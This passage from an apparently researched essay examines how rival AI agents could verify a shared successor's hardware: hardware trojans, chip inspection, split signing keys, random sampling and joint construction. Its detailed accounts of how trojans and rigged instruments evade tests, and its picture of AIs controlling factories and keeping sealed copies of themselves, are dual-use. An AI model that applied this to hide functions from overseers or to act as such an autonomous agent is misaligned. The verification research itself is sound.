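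A and B would use different models, because each would have its own old agent write its tools. This protects them less if both agents were built from the same base model, or if both learned to program from public code that B's makers had doctored. Hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base model.

A can also get a second compiler without asking an AI to write one. Wheeler suggests using one much older than the compiler under test, because its authors could hardly have aimed a backdoor at a program that nobody had designed yet. He advises against downloading an old version, because someone could have altered it since. A would want the original disk, stored somewhere B's makers had no reason to go.

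## When the chip itself has been altered

Two rivals who have rebuilt the compiler and agreed on the binary still have to run it on a processor, which may contain a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the chip's circuit. Software is a poor way to detect a trojan because the detection program may be running on the altered chip. A software update can't remove the trojan either.

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) divides a hardware attack into a trigger, the rare condition that sets it off, and a payload, its effect. For example, B could alter a processor so that anyone who sends it one particular 128-bit number gets full control. If A tried a trillion numbers a second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years.

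### Where a chip can be changed

A chip passes through many hands, and B could make the change at any of these stages:

- Design files: engineers describe the circuit in a programming language, and design software translates the description into a layout, the exact pattern of transistors and wires. That software is a kind of compiler, so Thompson's attack could work here too.
- Licensed blocks: designers buy ready-made circuits from other companies and may not examine them closely.
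- Factory: most design companies send the finished layout to an outside manufacturer, called a foundry. One employee with access to the files could change it.
- Packaging: another company often encloses the bare chip and attaches its connections.
- Delivery: someone can swap the chip on the way to the customer.

*Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) cites a case of fraud at the delivery stage, in which US prosecutors charged the chip broker VisionTech in 2010 with selling fake chips, many of them meant for train brakes, fighter-jet radar and missile control. The fakes were not trojans, and according to the paper, nobody had yet reported a trojan in practice. Most of the evidence about trojans therefore comes from researchers who designed their own.

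### A change that leaves the layout looking the same

Manufacturers dope the silicon in a transistor, an electrical switch, with small amounts of other elements to make its parts conduct in different ways. Becker and colleagues changed only the doping. In an inverter, a circuit that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, the change permanently connects the output to the power supply and disconnects it from ground. The inverter then always outputs 1, although every wire and transistor is where the layout puts it.

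They applied this to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces 128-bit numbers for use in secret keys. Their version fixes most of the generator's internal state at values the attacker knows, leaving only *n* bits unpredictable. The generator encrypts that state before it outputs anything, so its output still looks random. With *n* = 32, the numbers passed a standard set of statistical tests. But anyone who knows the fixed values has to try only about 4.3 billion possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

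Intel's design also tests itself at every startup by feeding a known input through the generator and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the result with a stored value. Because the attacker knows the input in advance, they can try sets of fixed values until one gives the right checksum, which takes about two billion attempts on average. A self-test with inputs that A chose after manufacture would prevent this, since B couldn't prepare for them.

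This trojan is always active, so it needs no trigger, and none of its outputs is recognisably wrong. In a second design, Becker and colleagues changed the doping so that a circuit's power consumption revealed an encryption key, while its outputs stayed correct. A test that compares the circuit's outputs with the expected ones can't detect that change.

The random number generator is the more worrying target for A. If B altered the one in A's own equipment, B could predict the challenges A would send and the secret numbers A uses to check the successor's work.

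Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that electron microscopes can reveal changes in doping, which Becker and colleagues had believed microscopes would usually miss. They removed a test chip's upper layers and could tell all four combinations of doping apart in the images. Finding such a trojan is still expensive, because they had to photograph the layer where the wires meet the silicon, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wiring.

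### A trigger made from a capacitor

Changes in doping can only modify existing circuits, which makes it hard to add an elaborate trigger. Yang and colleagues instead added a tiny circuit, called A2, in an empty part of the layout.

Processors keep a bit that records whether the current program is an ordinary one or part of the operating system, which may do anything. A2 changes this bit. Its trigger is a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, connected to a wire that ordinary programs rarely switch on and off. Each time the wire switches, a smaller capacitor passes on some charge, and the voltage rises by:

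rise = C_small × (V_full − V_now) / (C_small + C_large)

Suppose the large capacitor has nine times the capacity of the small one. Each time the wire switches, the large capacitor's voltage rises by a tenth of the remaining gap to full voltage. Starting from zero, it reaches 10%, 19% and 27% of full voltage, and passes 50% on the seventh switch. If the threshold is 50%, the attack takes effect at that point. Charge leaks away between switches, so a wire that switches only occasionally never charges the capacitor to the threshold. An attacker who knows about the trojan triggers it by running a program that switches the wire rapidly.

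Yang and colleagues had the chip manufactured, and the attack worked on all ten copies they tested from −25°C to 100°C. At 120 million switches a second, the smaller of their two trigger designs needed an average of 7.4 switches to fire. None of five ordinary test programs set it off.

Functional tests miss A2 because testers have no reason to switch that one wire so often. Simulating the original design doesn't help, since the foundry adds the circuit afterwards. Ordinary simulators would miss it even if given the altered layout, because they treat every wire as a 0 or a 1 and don't model a slowly charging capacitor. The trigger can be as small as a single logic gate, whereas a digital version with the same function took 91 standard circuits. The trigger delayed the wire it was attached to by about a trillionth of a second, far less than the normal variation between chips.

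Defenders have since built detectors for this kind of trojan. *DELTA* reports that two of them, R2D2 and BIAS, have worked, and proposes a stealthier trigger.

### Comparing a chip with its design

A more direct check is to photograph the chip and compare it with the layout. Designers assemble most of a digital chip from a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as inverters. A checker can therefore see whether each cell in the photographs is the type the layout specifies.

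In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four generations of chip. One team made ten changes for each chip, adding some cells and replacing others. It changed the design files, which creates the same mismatch as changing the chip but avoids manufacturing altered chips. The other team ground and etched away the silicon from the back, took electron-microscope images and used software to look for differences between the images and the design files. In the results below, a smaller number of nanometres (nm) means a newer generation with smaller features.

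| Generation | Cells checked | Area imaged | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

Finding 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive, and 517 false alarms are few enough to check by hand. All three missed changes were on the newest chip, and each swapped one cell for another. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, suggests in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably catch those too.

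In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to test whether better pictures would be enough. They compared cells by their vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged many copies of each cell to remove noise. This method found every change Puschner and colleagues had made, but it raised more false alarms than the original method on the 65 nm chip.

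But those changes were at random positions, and a real attacker would choose more carefully. In the 28 nm library, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells that do different things but have identical patterns of vias, so a sharper image of the vias wouldn't tell them apart. Many of the most similar pairs were opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged.

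They then designed a trojan using such pairs. In the layout of a small open-source processor, they swapped two inverters and buffers so that the check on a program's permissions always passed. A 65 nm version needed three swaps. They didn't manufacture either chip. The trojan has no trigger, so a tester who tried a forbidden operation would notice it. A version that waited for a signal would need more swaps.

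To fix this, the designer avoids the nine types of cell in those five pairs. Doing so in the 28 nm processor increased its area by only 0.013% and its power consumption by only 0.022%. An attacker could still put in one of the avoided cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

Designers can also try to leave an attacker no room on the chip to add anything. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on layouts for a 7 nm process, in which 23 designers in four teams defended against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

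All this assumes an attacker with limited powers. Dorschel and colleagues consider only swaps between cells from the same library, because they think no practical defence exists against a foundry that can do whatever it likes. B would have that freedom if it owned the foundry.

### Looking through the back of a chip

Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared light at wavelengths a little over 1,000 nm. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, uses this to photograph a chip through its back while the chip is on its circuit board. The equipment is an ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed, a microscope lens and two infrared lamps. The method works only on chips whose packaging leaves the back exposed, but many chips are packaged this way.

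The drawback is low resolution. Huang's sharpest picture has pixels 1.13 micrometres wide, which is more than the height of a logic gate in a 28 nm chip (about 0.8 micrometres). The method can show the size and position of a block of memory, but not a swapped cell or a change in doping.

Huang therefore combines infrared imaging with self-tests. A self-test can check individual gates, but a trojan might include extra circuitry that fakes the right answers. If the test depends on enough of the chip's internal state, that circuitry has to be large, and so would show up in infrared. He roughly estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nm, but this assumes that the attacker can't scatter the extra gates across the chip.

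### The size of an AI chip

Rubin, NVIDIA's current processor for data centres, has 336 billion transistors. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) reports that it consists of two pieces of silicon of about 800 mm² each, made with a 3 nm process. Each of Huang's infrared pixels would cover about 270 of Rubin's transistors.

An electron microscope could show much more, but at the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 28 nm chip, one microscope would take nearly seven years to scan 1,600 mm². If the smaller features required pixels a third as wide, it would take about 60 years. If false alarms occurred at the same rate per square millimetre as on the 28 nm chip, there would also be about 600,000 of them.

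These numbers rule out the method for most customers, though perhaps not for a rival AI with its own factories. A thousand microscopes would finish in about three weeks, and an AI could look through 600,000 suspicious cells. It would have more trouble with cells that look alike, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to become more common as features shrink, although they had only one 28 nm library to study and nothing newer.

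### Why one clean chip doesn't clear the rest

Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope involves removing its layers, so A can never use a chip that it has fully inspected. Suppose B delivers a thousand processors, and A takes one apart and finds it clean. If B chose which one, A has learnt nothing about the other 999. If A chose it at random, A has learnt something, but B may have altered only the three processors that will issue orders to the factories.

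Chips from one production run are usually identical because the foundry prints them all from the same masks, which work like stencils. But B could keep a second set of masks, or swap chips after production. The label doesn't reliably identify the chip inside either. Huang once dissolved the casings of memory cards sold under one brand name and found many different chips.

Some X-ray methods can map a chip's transistors without destroying the chip, but they need an X-ray source the size of a building, and few of these exist. The chip would have to travel there and back, and someone could replace it on the return journey.

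A could also measure a chip's power consumption or timing and compare the results with those of a "golden chip", one known to be clean. A would have to measure the golden chip before imaging it to confirm that it is clean, because imaging destroys it. According to Becker and colleagues, the comparison typically finds only trojans that make up at least a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the design. A ten-thousandth of Rubin is about 34 million transistors, roughly ten times as many as Intel's first Pentium had.

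A therefore can't expect to confirm that a modern AI chip made by B is unaltered. A does better with arrangements that still work if some of the chips have been altered.

### Chips whose maker doesn't know their job

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made of many small logic blocks. After delivery, its owner decides how the blocks connect, and can turn the same chip into a processor, a radio or anything else that fits. A foundry that wants to alter the bit recording a program's privileges therefore doesn't know where on the chip that bit will be, and the owner can move it every time they load the design.

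Gabriel Somlo of Carnegie Mellon University used an FPGA to build what he calls a self-hosting computer. Its processor design, operating system and tools are open source, and the computer can rebuild all of them itself, including the file that configures the FPGA. If the compiler has first passed diverse double-compiling, trusting the computer mostly means trusting its source code and the blank FPGA.

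The blank FPGA can still contain a trojan. B could alter the part that loads the configuration, so that a secret signal lets B read or replace the design. Somlo's computer also runs at tens of megahertz, compared with thousands of megahertz for an ordinary processor. It couldn't run a large neural network at a useful speed, but it could check signatures, compare hashes or, slowly, compile the successor's code.

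### A slow chip that checks a fast one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposes using two chips (an ASIC is a chip made for one job). An advanced foundry that nobody has to trust makes a fast chip, which does the computation and proves that the answer is right. A foundry that the owner trusts makes a slower, older kind of chip, which checks the proof.

Their system, Zebra, represents the computation as layers of additions and multiplications. The slow chip sends the fast one random challenges about each layer in turn, starting from the output. If the output is wrong, the fast chip can pass these checks only by also giving a wrong value for the layer before, and so on back to the input, which the slow chip can check directly. By their formula, a wrong output from a computation with 20 layers of about 16,000 operations each has less than one chance in a quadrillion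 of passing.

That limit holds however much computing power the cheat has, which matters if the cheat is a superintelligence. But it holds only if the fast chip can't predict the questions, so a slow chip with Becker's random number generator would be useless.

The proofs add a large overhead. Zebra is more efficient than running the whole computation on the slow, trusted chip only when the fast chip's technology is more than a decade ahead and the computation involves tens of thousands of operations. In the two applications studied, the gain was at most two- or threefold, and Zebra still used orders of magnitude more resources than the fast chip would without proofs. The trusted chip also needs regular deliveries of a hard drive containing encrypted numbers prepared in advance.

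Still, this would suit a rival whose foundries are decades behind. Wahby and colleagues based much of their analysis on a 350 nm chip checking the work of a 7 nm one. Newer systems can prove that a whole language model's output was computed correctly, so the successor could run on B's fastest processors while A makes only the chip that checks the proofs.

A has to make the proof-checking chip itself, or at least not leave it to B. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose in *Provably safe systems* that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof of safety, and point out that checking proofs takes only "inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware". But a proof about a checking chip's design doesn't cover a chip altered during manufacture, and an altered checker could accept any proof that B sent it.

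### The same computation on each rival's chips

The rivals can avoid proofs by running the successor twice, once on chips A made and once on chips B made, and comparing the outputs. A's factories carry out an order only if A's chips have computed the same one, and B's factories check against B's chips in the same way, so neither rival has to trust the other's chips. If B's chip changes "paperclip" to "thumbtack", the two orders differ and A's factories don't act.

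Honest results have to match to the last bit, just as when the rivals train the weights twice. If they don't match, repeating the disputed step shows whose chip made the error.

Wahby and colleagues object that using two foundries gives no assurance if the foundries collude. They consider collusion a real possibility because so few advanced foundries exist. A and B have little reason to collude against themselves. But if both order chips from the same foundry in Taiwan, a third party there could put the same trojan in both sets of chips, and the outputs would match.

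Keeping a secret is harder than catching a false result, because each extra chip that holds the secret could leak it. If a computation runs on three chips, and each independently has a 10% chance of containing a trojan, there is about a 27% chance that at least one is bad and can leak the secret. A false result gets through only if all three are bad, which has a 0.1% chance. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes the same point about the companies that operate machines, arguing that more operators make a result more trustworthy but a secret less safe.

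| Number of chips | Chance that all are bad (a false result can pass) | Chance that at least one is bad (a secret can leak) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The key used to sign the successor's orders is the secret that most needs protection. If the key is on B's chips as well as A's, a trojan could pass it to B's old agent, which could then sign orders as the successor.

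### Splitting a secret between chips

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) removes this conflict by never putting the whole key on any chip. Each chip holds a share, and all of them must take part in signing.

In a toy version, the key is 58, and every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 97. The key is split into two shares that add up to it, 21 on A's chip and 37 on B's. Knowing 37 doesn't help B find the key, because A's share could be any number from 0 to 96, so every key is equally possible. The signature on the message 5 is 5 times the key, which is 290 and leaves a remainder of 96. To produce it, A's chip multiplies 5 by 21 and gets 8, and B's chip multiplies 5 by 37 and gets 88. The two results add up to 96, and neither chip has ever held 58. B could work out A's share from the 8, so the real scheme hides each partial result with fresh random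 numbers.

The chips also create the key together. Each picks a random share and calculates a public number from it, and the public numbers combine into the public key that others use to check signatures. Before revealing its public number, each chip has to send the others a hash of it. Otherwise, the last chip could wait to see the other numbers and then choose its own so that it knows the private key for the combined public key.

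The key is now safe if at least one chip has not been compromised. With *k* chips and the same 10% risk for each, the chance of that is 1 − 0.1ᵏ, or 99.9% for three chips. Mavroudis and colleagues built a circuit board with 120 chips and found that the extra computation for signing and decryption was under 1%.

The method is efficient for a few operations, such as signing. Running an entire program on data split this way is also possible, but it is slower and needs much more communication between the chips. Drean, Jepsen and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, instead compute on data that stays encrypted throughout. The processor then has no secrets to leak and only has to compute correctly. Computing on encrypted data is very slow, so this approach suits a small, sensitive part of the successor's work better than all of it.

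Rivals would naturally put one share on A's chips and one on B's, so that an order is valid only if both have signed it. B can't forge an order, but it can stop its chips from signing, and then the successor couldn't command anything. The rivals would need to decide beforehand what the factories do when no valid order arrives.

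## Building the successor under joint monitoring

A struggles to check a machine that B built alone, because B had every chance to hide something in it. The rivals could instead build the successor together, with each watching every step. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed this on the forum LessWrong as a way for AIs to enforce their agreements:

1. The AIs bargain until they agree on a joint decision algorithm, the program that will make decisions for both.
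2. They build a new machine together, and each monitors the construction to make sure that the machine really runs that program.
3. Each transfers all its resources to the new machine and shuts down.

Dai credited an earlier version to Tim Freeman. In that version, an AI proves to another AI what program it runs by letting a new machine replace it. Both AIs watch the construction, then the old AI hands its resources to the new machine and shuts down. If each AI did this, each would know the other's source code, and they could cooperate like the programs in open-source game theory. But one of them would have to go first. Dai's version needs only one new machine, which acts for both sides.

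Dai wanted to replace courts, not bargaining. Joint construction enforces whatever deal the AIs reach, but it doesn't help them reach one.

### The construction-service game

When another LessWrong member asked for a version precise enough to program, Dai described a game. A construction service takes a string of text from each player and builds one machine for each distinct string, with that string as its program. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to a machine, which from then on makes all of that player's moves. Finally, the machines and any players who kept their resources play a prisoner's dilemma.

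As in Oesterheld's example, defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff and cooperating adds 3 to the other's. A and B submit the same program, so the service builds a single machine, A'. A' cooperates for both players if both have transferred, and otherwise defects.

| | B transfers | B keeps its resources and defects |
|---|---|---|
| A transfers | 3 each | 1 each |
| A keeps its resources and defects | 1 each | 1 each |

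Each player does at least as well by transferring its resources as by keeping them, whatever the other does. If B submitted a different program, the service would build two machines. A's machine would detect that B hadn't transferred to it and would defect, leaving B with at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only its own choice, so submitting the common program and transferring is an equilibrium.

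It is also an equilibrium for both to do nothing and get 1 each, because A gains nothing by transferring if B is certain to keep its resources. They have to settle on the better outcome when they bargain.

B gains nothing here by showing one program and running another, because the service builds the machine from the string that B submits.

### If one side keeps its resources

The stakes are higher outside the game, because if A transfers its factories and shuts down while B keeps everything, A no longer exists to defend itself. Dai addresses this with a clause in the program of the successor, A'. A' carries out the joint plan only if both A and B have transferred. If only one has, A' acts exactly as that one would have acted.

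For example, suppose A hands over 600 factories while B keeps its 400. A' then runs the 600 factories as A would have, including fighting B if A would have fought. A loses nothing by going first, so the rivals don't need to transfer at the same instant. If they did, each would be tempted to wait for the other.

Under the clause, B would learn how A intends to fight. A' could act as A would only if it contained A's goals, knowledge and plans, and B has to inspect all of A' before approving it. A could instead leave a sealed copy of itself in storage, and A' could return the factories to that copy if B cheated. B would then need to know that the copy will be destroyed if nobody cheats.

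A' also has to know whether B has transferred control of all its resources. B might hand over 399 factories and keep the one that makes weapons, or hand over all 400 with a hidden override in their controllers. Some resources are hard to transfer, such as a promise of help from a third party that may not recognise the successor.

### What the service has to provide

Dai acknowledged that he was assuming the necessary technology into existence. A real construction service would have to do at least five things:

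- build exactly the program that the parties submitted, on hardware with no hidden functions
- build no secret second copy, which could impersonate the successor
- let both parties watch closely enough to confirm this, without letting either interfere
- make transfers irreversible, so that B can't take back its factories after A has shut down
- give the machine accurate information about who has transferred what

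Whoever runs the service may also have their own interests. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Crapis and colleagues warn that existing ways of making binding commitments are vulnerable when the mediator or a user acts strategically. Their examples come from blockchains, where people who control the order of transactions can profit from that control.

*Building trusted third parties* describes how the rivals could create a neutral builder themselves. A supplies a machine that can copy itself. In each generation, B picks one copy to take apart and the other to make the next generation. B is certain to find out if both copies are dishonest, and has an even chance if only one is. The chance that a dishonest line survives *n* generations is therefore at most 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a thousand after ten.

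This assumes that B can recognise a dishonest copy. Like Thompson's compiler, A's machine could pass a hidden change to its descendants, and it might erase the change when B starts the inspection. To prevent the erasure, the essay suggests cutting the power and separating the machine's computer from the parts that do the assembly, so that neither has time to alter the other. The proposal also depends on a self-copying machine, which the rivals would first have to invent.

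### Two governments and one measuring device

Governments face a smaller version of this problem in nuclear disarmament. If a country promises to dismantle 500 warheads, inspectors need to know that the objects in its containers are warheads, but the country won't let them see how it makes its weapons. Researchers have therefore worked since the early 1990s on information barriers, devices that measure an object's radiation and show only whether the object passes the test.

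Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain why it is hard to build a measuring device that both sides of an inspection trust. The host country must be confident that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspectors must be confident that it reports the true result. After thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a device that satisfied both.

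Glaser says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the device and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light". *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009) calls this a hidden switch. The information barrier conceals the switch by stopping inspectors from seeing the data that would expose the fraud.

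Rival AIs have an advantage here. Both already know the successor's design, so A can inspect almost everything except the secret keys.

The United Kingdom and Norway have tried joint construction. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes an information barrier that their scientists began developing together in 2007, using standard commercial components. It checks whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium exceeds an agreed threshold. In 2012, they tested it on plutonium at a nuclear site in Scotland. They still had to work out how to interpret its results for an unknown object outside the laboratory.

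The two countries also rehearsed an inspection in 2010, with Britain as host and Norway as inspector. The British side withheld the building plans and described the building so ambiguously that the inspectors misunderstood its purpose. The inspectors couldn't identify routes someone might use to remove material, and they had too little information to judge whether the host could fool a radiation detector.

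These were friendly countries practising for an imaginary treaty. They concluded that a cooperative host helps, but only clear procedures agreed in advance protect inspectors if the host's behaviour changes. Two rival AIs could make inspection easier by building the successor on an empty site, where neither has older secrets to protect.

### Choosing at random what to use and what to take apart

Inspectors can trust a device more if its maker can't predict which copy they will use. Arms-control researchers have developed a procedure called random selection:

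1. The host supplies several copies of the device, all supposedly identical.
2. The inspectors choose one or more at random for the real measurement.
3. They choose others at random and take them to their own laboratory, where they may take them apart.
4. Nobody uses the dismantled copies again.

The inspectors have to choose before any device measures a warhead. Afterwards, the device may contain secrets, and the host won't let it leave.

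A could apply the same procedure to processors that B supplies for the successor. Suppose B delivers *n* processors, *b* of which it has altered, and A takes apart *k* at random. If A recognises every altered processor it takes apart, the chance that all of them escape is:

C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The formula divides the number of samples with no altered processor by the total number of possible samples. With five processors, two of them altered, A can choose ten pairs to take apart. Three of those pairs contain only unaltered processors, so B escapes detection 30% of the time.

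Now suppose B delivers 1,000 processors and A takes apart 300. If ten are altered, A has about a 3% chance of missing all of them, but if only one is altered, A has a 70% chance of missing it. To have a 97% chance of finding a single altered processor, A would have to destroy 970.

A can do much better by also assigning each remaining processor's job at random. Suppose one of the 700 will sign the successor's orders, and B needs to control that one.

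| Processors B alters | Chance that A finds none of them | Chance that A finds none and one of them signs the orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 34% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.04% |

B's best choice is to alter three processors, which gives it about a 1 in 680 chance of success. If it alters more, A will probably find one, and if it alters fewer, they will probably end up in unimportant jobs. But this protection disappears if an altered processor can do harm in any job, for example because every processor holds the same secret key. B's chances are then those in the middle column.

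Both rivals should take part in the draw, since B might be able to predict A's random numbers and might suspect A of choosing processors that suit A. Each secretly picks a number from 0 to 999 and publishes a hash of the number together with a long random string. Without the string, the other could find the number by trying all thousand possibilities. They then reveal their numbers and strings, add the numbers and keep the last three digits. If A picked 371 and B picked 845, the total is 1,216 and they take processor 216. Neither can steer the result, because each committed to a number before seeing the other's. The rivals should treat a refusal to reveal a number as cheating, since B might refuse whenever it disliked the result.

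### Electronics from the 1970s

Taking apart and examining one of NVIDIA's largest AI processors would take nearly seven years with one electron microscope, so 300 would take about 2,000 years. Kütt and Glaser avoid this problem by using a much simpler chip.

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, compared with 336 billion in NVIDIA's Rubin. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, worked out its complete circuit and built a replica from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser doubt that anyone understands another processor as well at the circuit level.

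They give two reasons to trust such old electronics. The computer has so little processing power that hiding a useful backdoor in it would be extremely difficult. And a manufacturer in the 1970s could not plausibly have built in a weakness that would defeat a device nobody had yet designed. Wheeler's advice to check a new compiler with a much older one relies on similar reasoning.

The old computer was powerful enough for the job. Its program takes up about 4,000 bytes. It counts 262,144 flashes of radiation in two or three minutes, sorts them into 12 energy ranges and compares the totals with those of a reference object. In 150 measurements of each, it clearly distinguished the reference object from one with a weak extra radioactive source. Both objects were small laboratory sources, not warheads.

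A chip's age is hard to prove, though, because manufacturers still make the 6502, and a host could supply a new, altered chip and claim that it was old. Kütt and Glaser plan to look for ways to confirm a chip's age, or to use X-rays to compare its circuit with the known design. They also had to make two new circuit cards to connect the radiation detector, and inspectors would have to check those too.

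A 6502 couldn't run the successor's neural network, but it could compare the orders that A's chips and B's chips each compute, and pass an order on only if the two match. Both rivals depend on this comparison. The hashes of the two orders are 32 bytes each, and a 6502 can compare them in about a thousandth of a second.

### Hardware for AI treaties

Researchers who study AI treaties want similar devices for data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes one scheme that would put narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and add another data centre that both sides have verified, where they could run computations without exposing private data.

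*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a security system called a flexHEG to AI chips. A small "guarantee processor" checks how the owner uses the chip, and a tamper-proof enclosure protects both the processor and the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) specifies that outsiders should be able to audit the guarantee processor.

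Rivals would still have to agree on who designs and makes these parts. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, consider several possibilities:

- Adapt an existing commercial design. This is quick, but companies rush chips to market and rarely plan for attacks by governments. People have also long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards.
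- Design everything together from the beginning. Each party has to justify every choice, which makes it harder to slip in a subtle weakness.
- Use two guarantee processors, one from each side, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Both sides still have to trust whatever compares the outputs, so each might build its own enclosure around it, one inside the other.
- Let each side make the enclosures for the other's chips. A then has every reason to build one that B can't open. This wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, because A could hide a way to shut down B's chips.

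The most promising design for the successor seems to be two guarantee processors with a simple comparison between them, because A needs to understand only its own processor and the comparison. Aarne and Petrie accept that duplication would add to the cost, but hope the security hardware will be cheap compared with the AI chip it protects. Rivals dividing a universe could afford the duplication even if it were expensive.

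They also describe how to monitor a factory, where each side keeps a representative. The machines can make any other design only with an international body's permission, and independent laboratories test every guarantee processor. Inspectors then test one finished device in a thousand much more thoroughly and physically image at least some of those. Customers receive devices at random, so nobody can arrange to buy a compromised batch.

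At this sampling rate, inspectors have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered device for the thorough tests if 1,000 were altered, but only a 1% chance if ten were. The sampling rate may be acceptable for a treaty that limits large training runs, since a cheat would need many chips. It is far too low for the successor, because B may need only a few. Aarne and Petrie note that someone could steal a powerful model by compromising a single device.

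*If you can't trust then verify* proposes that rivals physically inspect the perimeter of a data centre instead of relying on a chip that both sides trust. According to the essay, the United States and Russia never agreed on such a chip in decades of arms-control talks, though each trusted its own.

In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya describes a device for such a perimeter. All data leaving the building travels as light through glass fibres. A splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, sends copies of the light to both sides. It contains no transistors or software, and inspectors can see through it. Each side reads its copy with a processor that it alone trusts.

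If A's processor is supposed to send A only hashes of B's data, B can check this by reading everything the processor sends and recalculating the hashes. Another component overwrites the parts of each message that could hide a coded message, and both sides check its work. Rivals could use the same arrangement to see every order that leaves the successor's building. However, the arrangement doesn't block coded messages coming in, so B's old agent might still be able to send the successor secret instructions.

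Much of this hardware didn't exist when its designers described it. Cankaya and his colleagues tested their device only in simulation, though they say most of the components are already on the market. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that early versions may have to compromise on security. Aarne and Petrie expect the enclosure to be especially difficult, because engineers can prove that a circuit's logic is correct but can't do the same for physical defences.

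*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that calls for tamper-resistant monitoring built into AI chips, which the treaty's members would still have to develop. Until then, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. The United States and China would also verify compliance independently instead of relying on a shared inspector.

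Mutual inspection of software is further along. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that several organisations could inspect the same code and then run it on their private data. Such experiments rely on technologies like confidential computing, so rivals who used the same approach would be exposed to the weaknesses of today's attestation hardware.

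### If the weaker party can't follow the work

Joint monitoring helps A only if A understands what it sees. Suppose B is decades ahead in chipmaking. A watches every step, but B's trojan depends on a physical effect that A hasn't discovered. If A recognises only one in ten of the altered processors it takes apart, the chance that ten altered processors all escape detection rises from 3% to about 74%.

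*Building trusted third parties* accepts that its protocol fails when one side's technology is far more advanced. It treats this as a minor problem because the more advanced side would take over the other instead of negotiating. That is too optimistic, because war harms even the winner, and a side that can cheat undetected has an extra reason to offer a deal.

It would be better to let the weaker party set the technical limits. A could insist that the parts it has to trust contain nothing more advanced than A could have made itself. B's faster chips could still do most of the computing if they proved to a slow chip made by A that their results were correct. The successor would lose some speed, but B should accept that if it really wants the merger, since a deal that A can't check is worth little to A.

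B can also explain its work. A may be able to check a mathematical proof that it could never have found, so B can convince A that a program or circuit design is sound even if B is much cleverer. This doesn't work as well for physical objects, because a proof about a chip's design can't show that the manufactured chip matches it. A also can't protect itself against physics it doesn't know. For example, if B could secretly change a chip from a distance, even a chip as simple as the 6502 wouldn't be safe.

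### If A's instruments are already compromised

B may have tampered with A's microscopes, cameras and computers years before the negotiations began. A microscope with a hidden switch could display the approved layout no matter which chip was under it, and A would honestly report that every sample was clean.

A can test its instruments by secretly altering some chips and checking whether the microscope shows the changes. This would expose a microscope that always displays the approved layout, but not one that hides only the particular change B intends to make. To rig a microscope that way, B would have to know in advance what the change would look like, or be able to update the microscope later. A should therefore prefer instruments made before anyone designed the successor, and keep them off every network. A should also prefer simple instruments, such as a microscope that records on photographic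 film, because it has no software that could edit the picture.

Arms-control researchers also recommend "blind buying", in which inspectors buy components and compilers without letting the seller know what they are for. Aarne and Petrie suggest paying teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to sneak something past the factory's monitors. A could use such a team to test its own inspectors without telling them when the attempt will happen.

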